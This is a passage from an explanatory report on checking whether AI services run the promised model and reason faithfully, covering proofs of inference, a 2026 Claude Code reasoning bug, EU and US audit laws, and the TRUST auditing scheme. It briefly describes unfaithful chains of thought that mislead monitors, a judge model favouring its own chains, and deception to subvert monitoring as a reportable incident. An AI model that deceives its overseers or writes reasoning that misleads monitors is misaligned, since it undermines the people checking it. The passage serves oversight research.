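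*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares just one answer per prompt from the service with many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all the answers, so answers that cluster at one end reveal a difference. The test also looks like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise. Both methods need a model whose weights are public. For closed models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares a service with its own earlier behaviour, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it was originally what the provider had promised. These tests all concern language models, and the results may not carry over to questions about images.

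#### Checks on ordinary traffic

Other checks run on real requests, for which nobody knows the right answer. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and similar tests could run on live traffic. If one English answer in 10,000 contains stray Thai text, examining 30,000 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a large service produces that many quickly. An operator can check for the token-selection fault by recalculating the most probable tokens exactly for a small sample of steps and confirming that the fast method found them. Misrouting isn't visible in the text, but an operator can count how many short requests reach the servers for long inputs.

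More general signals include the length of answers, the share of refusals and the share of labels for which the model reports no readable dose. A jump in any of them may indicate a fault, or only that the pharmacy has begun to receive more handwritten labels. The operator can tell which by sending the same scans to a reference server. If the reference shows the same jump, the inputs have changed, and any conformal thresholds may need recalibrating. If only the live service shows it, the service is at fault. The operator can make this comparison immediately and keep only the counts, without storing any scans.

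### Reasoning that went missing in 2026

Seven months after the first incident, Anthropic described another series of problems in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. This time the model servers worked correctly, and the faults lay in the products built around them. All three affected how much reasoning the model did, wrote or could still see:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten long waits. It restored the higher setting on 7 April.
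- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

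The second fault matters most for reasoning integrity. Claude normally has access to the reasoning behind its earlier edits, but after the bug took effect, it had access only to the latest block of reasoning. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. If a model in this state has to explain an earlier edit, it can only reconstruct a reason, which may be wrong even if it sounds plausible.

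The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. No number of single-question tests would have found it, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company has since promised to have more employees use the public version and to more gradually release changes that might lower quality.

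Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting and announced the change inside the product, but users still disputed whether the company had been open enough about it. Nine days before the post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported complaints about a decline. The head of Claude Code replied that the company had reduced the default effort because users found that Claude used too many tokens.

### Proving which model ran

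A cryptographic proof of inference can give a customer stronger evidence than a statistical test. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. For each answer, the provider then proves that the committed model produces that text from the given prompt. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

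Checking takes much less computation than running the model because the customer does not repeat every multiplication. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that each entry of a matrix product is a large sum, and that a protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million terms. In each round the customer sends a random challenge, and a prover who has cheated is almost certain to fail at least one. But the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network, so proving takes much more computation than answering.

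The overhead of such proofs has fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, and Solberg published Sable. The table compares them with zkLLM, a 2024 system. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

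| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics processor | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |

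FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as serving the same model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, but Solberg measured this against a different serving system, so the two ranges are not comparable. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. For a pharmacy with 20,000 such requests a day, proving every answer would cost $1,280 a day and produce about 2.8 terabytes of proofs. The pharmacy could instead demand proofs for 300 answers, chosen at random after the service has sent them, for about $19. If 1% of all answers came from a wrong model, the sample would include at least one of them with 95% probability.

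Methods that require less computation rely on less secure assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it relies on "separability" assumptions instead of the usual cryptographic ones. Trusted hardware, which certifies which program it is running, is also fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

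### What a proof of inference leaves out

The new systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only integers, because ordinary arithmetic with rounding is not exactly repeatable. This version can behave differently from the original. According to Solberg, FlashProve's most probable token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If positions were independent, then at the 6.8% rate a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in 1,000 times. Consistent with this, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice throughout. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer model. Solberg found that using the integer model lowered two Qwen3 models' scores on standard tests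 of knowledge and school mathematics by no more than 1.7 points.

The faults a proof can catch also depend on exactly what it proves. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token per request, taking the text before it as given, so it would most likely miss a serving fault that corrupted one random token out of 500. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser rule. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, and does not check random sampling. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and many chains of thought are longer. Sable checks all the tokens, the stopping point and the sampling, so it should catch a fault like the missing top token. But it does not hide the model's weights indefinitely, which for now limits it to models whose weights are public.

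*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove ordinary inference without converting it to integers, by checking random pieces of the computation and allowing for rounding. The provider would also commit to its hidden instructions and reasoning settings, so it could not secretly lower the effort. However, the default thresholds allow a provider to skip just under half of the computation. The largest full model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the paper states that it does not cover cases where the model itself shortens its chain of thought.

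No published proof seems to cover a complete VLM answering a question about an image. The closest figure comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which reports that zkPyTorch proves one run of the image classifier VGG-16 in 2.2 seconds per image, but needs 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter language model. A proof for a VLM would have to include the vision encoder and the software that resizes the image. Length would also be a problem, because an 896 × 896 pixel image takes up 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL, which would leave only 240 of FlashProve's 1,024 for the question, the reasoning and the answer.

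Even a complete proof for a VLM would show only that the committed model ran correctly. If the model misreads the 5 mg label as 8 mg and answers 16 mg, the proof is still valid, because the model did compute that answer. The proof would also be valid if the model had taken the answer from the pharmacist's note. Claude Code's requests in March and April 2026 would have had valid proofs too, since the servers correctly processed what they received, which was either a request for medium effort or a conversation missing its earlier reasoning.

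## What audits and legal certificates can attest

A proof of inference shows which model computed an answer. The law determines whether a company may sell that model for reading medicine labels and who has to check it first. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. These rules concern a system's results or its developer's procedures, and none of them requires evidence that a chain of thought is valid or faithful.

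### The European duties

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in products. These include medical devices, so a label reader that is part of one would have until then.

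The table lists the main duties in the text that the EU adopted in 2024, with the integrity properties each one touches.

| Duty | What the provider has to ensure | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions, and resilience to faults and manipulated inputs | Stability and correct execution; grounding only through the accuracy of the answers |
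| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of events that help to identify risks | Correct execution, if the records show which version ran |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can interpret the output, notice anomalies and override the system | Grounding and validity, if someone checks the image and the steps |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | A demonstration that the system meets the requirements | Only what the requirements cover |
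| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collection and analysis of performance data throughout the system's life | Correct execution, stability and grounding, if failures show up in the data |

None of the duties in the table concerns faithfulness. A label reader that copied every dose from the pharmacist's note would have excellent accuracy as long as the notes were right. The amended definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A reader that gives the right dose achieves that purpose, regardless of where it got the dose.

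The logging article doesn't mention chains of thought either. A provider might record only the time, the software version and the answer, and an investigator could not tell from these whether a wrong dose came from a misreading or from bad arithmetic. If the provider does keep the chain, it may still mislead the person overseeing the system. Article 14 warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the hint experiments described earlier, long chains full of references to the image misled an automatic monitor, and they may also mislead a busy pharmacist.

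Under the 2024 text, the providers of most stand-alone systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the CE marking on such a system is the provider's own statement that it meets the requirements. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices.

Two other articles come closer to covering reasoning. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article sets a test for whether the explanation names what caused the output, so a plausible account written afterwards might be enough.

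Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, for example by defining how to measure "appropriate" accuracy for a model that reads images. But their preparation has been delayed, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives as one reason compliance became harder than expected. A future standard could have providers measure how often a model's perception steps misdescribe the image, but the articles above do not require it to.

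The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equal or better protection. A medical label reader, for example, might then have to meet the corresponding medical-device rules instead.

### Auditing a developer's promises in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, regulates the developers of the largest models. Its audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

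Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harm from misread doses falls outside this definition, however many patients are affected.

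The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Because the developer writes the framework, it sets much of the standard that the auditor applies. Akerman, a law firm, compares the approach to securities law because the state requires disclosure but does not decide which models or outputs are good.

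An audit can still cover a model's reasoning indirectly. The developer's framework has to address the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. If the framework relies on monitoring chains of thought, the auditor has to establish that the monitoring takes place, and could reasonably ask how many violations it misses. The auditor has no commitment to check if the framework never mentions such monitoring.

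The developer also has to report certain incidents, including some outside testing in which a model deceives the developer to subvert monitoring. Recognising such deception may require reading the model's reasoning.

Audits and legal certificates hardly cover images. The developer's transparency report has to list a model's output modalities but not its input modalities. For a vision-language model that answers in text, the report could list only "text" and omit the fact that the model reads images.

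### California's rules for auditors

California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so one could specialise in testing whether a model's answers depend on the image.

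*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a framework for independent assessments. The law doesn't require any company to undergo an assessment, and it rules out state endorsement of any model. Two earlier versions went further, but the legislature enacted neither. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described one in which designated organisations would have certified developers and decertified models that fell short. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the other, which had minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems.

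*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, but this statement does not cover the model itself.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
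|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to undergo an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody under this law alone |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law's framework duties, and internal controls | Risks of an AI system or model, by methods the auditor proposes | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
| What the result means | The developer substantially complied, or deviated in stated ways | Relevant but not conclusive evidence in court, if the audit followed a standard identified under the law | Findings from an audit conducted under the law's rules |
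| When a model changes enough to matter | The developer sets the criteria | No rule | No rule |

Two provisions of AB 1405 would help a buyer who cares about a model's reasoning. Auditors must describe the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid, so a firm that advertised a test of faithfulness would have to explain why its results are credible. Auditors must also disclose in the audit report any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them, such as seeing only summaries when they needed the chains of thought.

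### When outsiders cannot see the reasoning

Such gaps are likely because several frontier developers show outside users only a summary of the reasoning. The summary can also introduce errors, such as leaving out a mention of the pharmacist's note or turning a confused chain into a tidy one. An outsider can still test whether answers are right and whether they change when the image does, but cannot establish whether the original chain was valid or faithful.

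Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. A competitor could use it for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first. The full text might also reveal sensitive training data.

Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Raw reasoning could qualify if the framework depends on monitoring it. But the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These rules suit document review better than an experiment that changes thousands of inputs and compares the answers. The law also does not expressly entitle auditors to run the model, only to access materials.

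In Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, the solution is to divide the reasoning among many checkers, none of whom sees all of it:

1. A language model breaks the chain into a graph with five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations.
2. The system sends each piece to suitable auditors: programs for calculations, language models for judgments of meaning, and people for difficult cases.
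3. The auditors commit to their votes in a scrambled form before anyone reveals a vote, so they cannot copy one another.
4. A quorum decides each piece, and a weighted total decides the whole chain.
5. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, stores the votes and verdicts. The reasoning itself is stored elsewhere.

Auditors earn a reward for each correct vote and risk a penalty for each wrong one. Suppose a share ρ of them vote wrongly on purpose and the others err at rate ε. An auditor is then right with probability a = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), and the paper's formula for a correct verdict on one piece, with k auditors and a quorum of q, reduces to

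Σ C(k, c) aᶜ (1 − a)ᵏ⁻ᶜ, summed from c = q to k

where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c auditors from k. The paper's example assumes that 10% of human auditors are malicious and that the rest err 30% of the time, so a = 0.63. With five auditors and a quorum of three, the verdict is right 73% of the time. For language models, with an assumed error rate of 5% and no malice, it is right 99.9% of the time.

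These figures assume that errors are independent, and the assumed 5% is far too optimistic for the models tested. On 200 annotated chains, six language models working alone were right between 52% and 68% of the time. A majority vote was right 68.7% of the time, and TRUST 72.4%. If five auditors with the models' average accuracy of 64% made independent errors, their majority would be right 74% of the time. The models therefore probably made some of the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with other language-model judges.

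Huang and colleagues claim in their abstract that TRUST guarantees correctness with up to 30% malicious participants, but they reversed at most 20% of the votes in their tests. At 20%, its accuracy fell to 63.4%, still the highest of the methods compared.

Another test measured whether a model favours its own reasoning chains. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own chains 44.4 percentage points more often than another model's. TRUST hides which model wrote a chain and showed no such bias, but it was only 34.1% accurate. GPT-OSS-20B alone was 60.9% accurate despite its bias, and Qwen-7B alone, which had written none of the chains, was 38.4% accurate.

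In the most favourable result, 15 doctoral students audited reasoning chains for ten school maths problems. TRUST scored an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working without it. Splitting the chains at random or into fixed lengths lowered the score to 0.40, so dividing them carefully seems to matter, but ten problems are too few to show much more.

The rewards could also undermine the audit. In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 units and a wrong one costs 8, with a probability of at most one half. An honest auditor who errs 30% of the time earns at least

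0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

units per piece on average. If 80% of the pieces are sound, someone who approves everything without reading earns at least

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.0

and gets a better reputation, because reputation follows the share of correct votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of auditors who approve everything, and propose planting pieces with known errors to expose them. The planted errors would have to be common enough, or the penalties high enough, to reverse this difference.

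TRUST is also slow. Building the graph takes five steps of 30 to 90 seconds each, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes before voting starts. TRUST is therefore better suited to auditing a sample of requests than every request.

All these tests used text. To check "The label reads 5 mg", an auditor needs at least part of the scan, which may show a patient's name. Sending only a crop of the dose protects the name but may hide a second dose elsewhere on the label. Auditors also cannot change the pharmacist's note and rerun the model, so they cannot test faithfulness in the sense used here, although the paper lists faithfulness among the things TRUST audits. Finally, the provider submits the chain, so without a proof of inference or similar evidence, auditors cannot know that the model wrote it.

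### What happens to a certificate after an update

A legal certificate describes a system at the time of assessment, but providers keep changing their systems. The 2024 text of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

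If a pharmacy's supplier starts using its stock-keeping label reader to advise patients on doses, the intended purpose has clearly changed. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify, because the provider has to determine whether the change affects compliance and can hardly know that without testing. The provider can describe planned updates in the first assessment, and updates that stay within the plan do not count as substantial changes.

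The supplier may not know about a change. If a company builds a label reader on someone else's model, a change to a default setting could reduce the amount of reasoning it gets from the same weights, as happened in Claude Code.

Technical guarantees expire much sooner than legal ones because new weights can invalidate them. Under the 2024 text, certificates from outside bodies last up to five years for AI in products and up to four years for other systems. A provider that updates its model every two months would release 24 versions in four years. Unless one of those updates was a substantial modification, the certificate could still be valid when every statistical result behind it was out of date.

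The definition doesn't list which tests to repeat. A sensible minimum would be a fixed set of questions to test accuracy, fresh calibration cases for any thresholds, and a sample of interventions to test faithfulness. Testing 300 labels with one misleading note, for example, takes 6,000 responses for each version if each label gets ten responses with the note and ten without.

Illinois mostly avoids this problem because its auditor does not certify a model. Developers have to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but they define what counts as substantial in their own frameworks. A developer could set that threshold high, though the auditor would still check whether the developer followed its own rule.

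### Certifying the process instead of the reasoning

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes audits as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Auditing processes makes sense because a company's testing procedure can stay the same through dozens of model updates, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it without publishing the model's chain of thought. No available method can certify that a model's reasoning about one patient's label is faithful, so a law requiring such a certificate would either stop the sale of these systems or produce certificates supported by little evidence.

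Certifying a model's reasoning could do harm. It would give developers a reason to reward chains of thought that look sound, and such training can make the chains less useful for monitoring.

The main objection to process audits is that a company can follow its process perfectly and still sell a model that misreads labels. Anthropic's evaluations missed the serving faults of 2025, and its code reviews missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in 2026. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that these checks took place while users received worse answers. Process audits also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

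The objection is strongest when a process has no measured result. A law could let developers choose their own monitor but require them to publish its error rates, the number of cases used to measure those rates, and the model version tested. For multimodal models, it could also require separate figures for questions that depend on an image. An auditor could then check whether a claimed false-positive rate was measured on 193 sound reasoning chains or on several thousand, and whether any of them involved an image.
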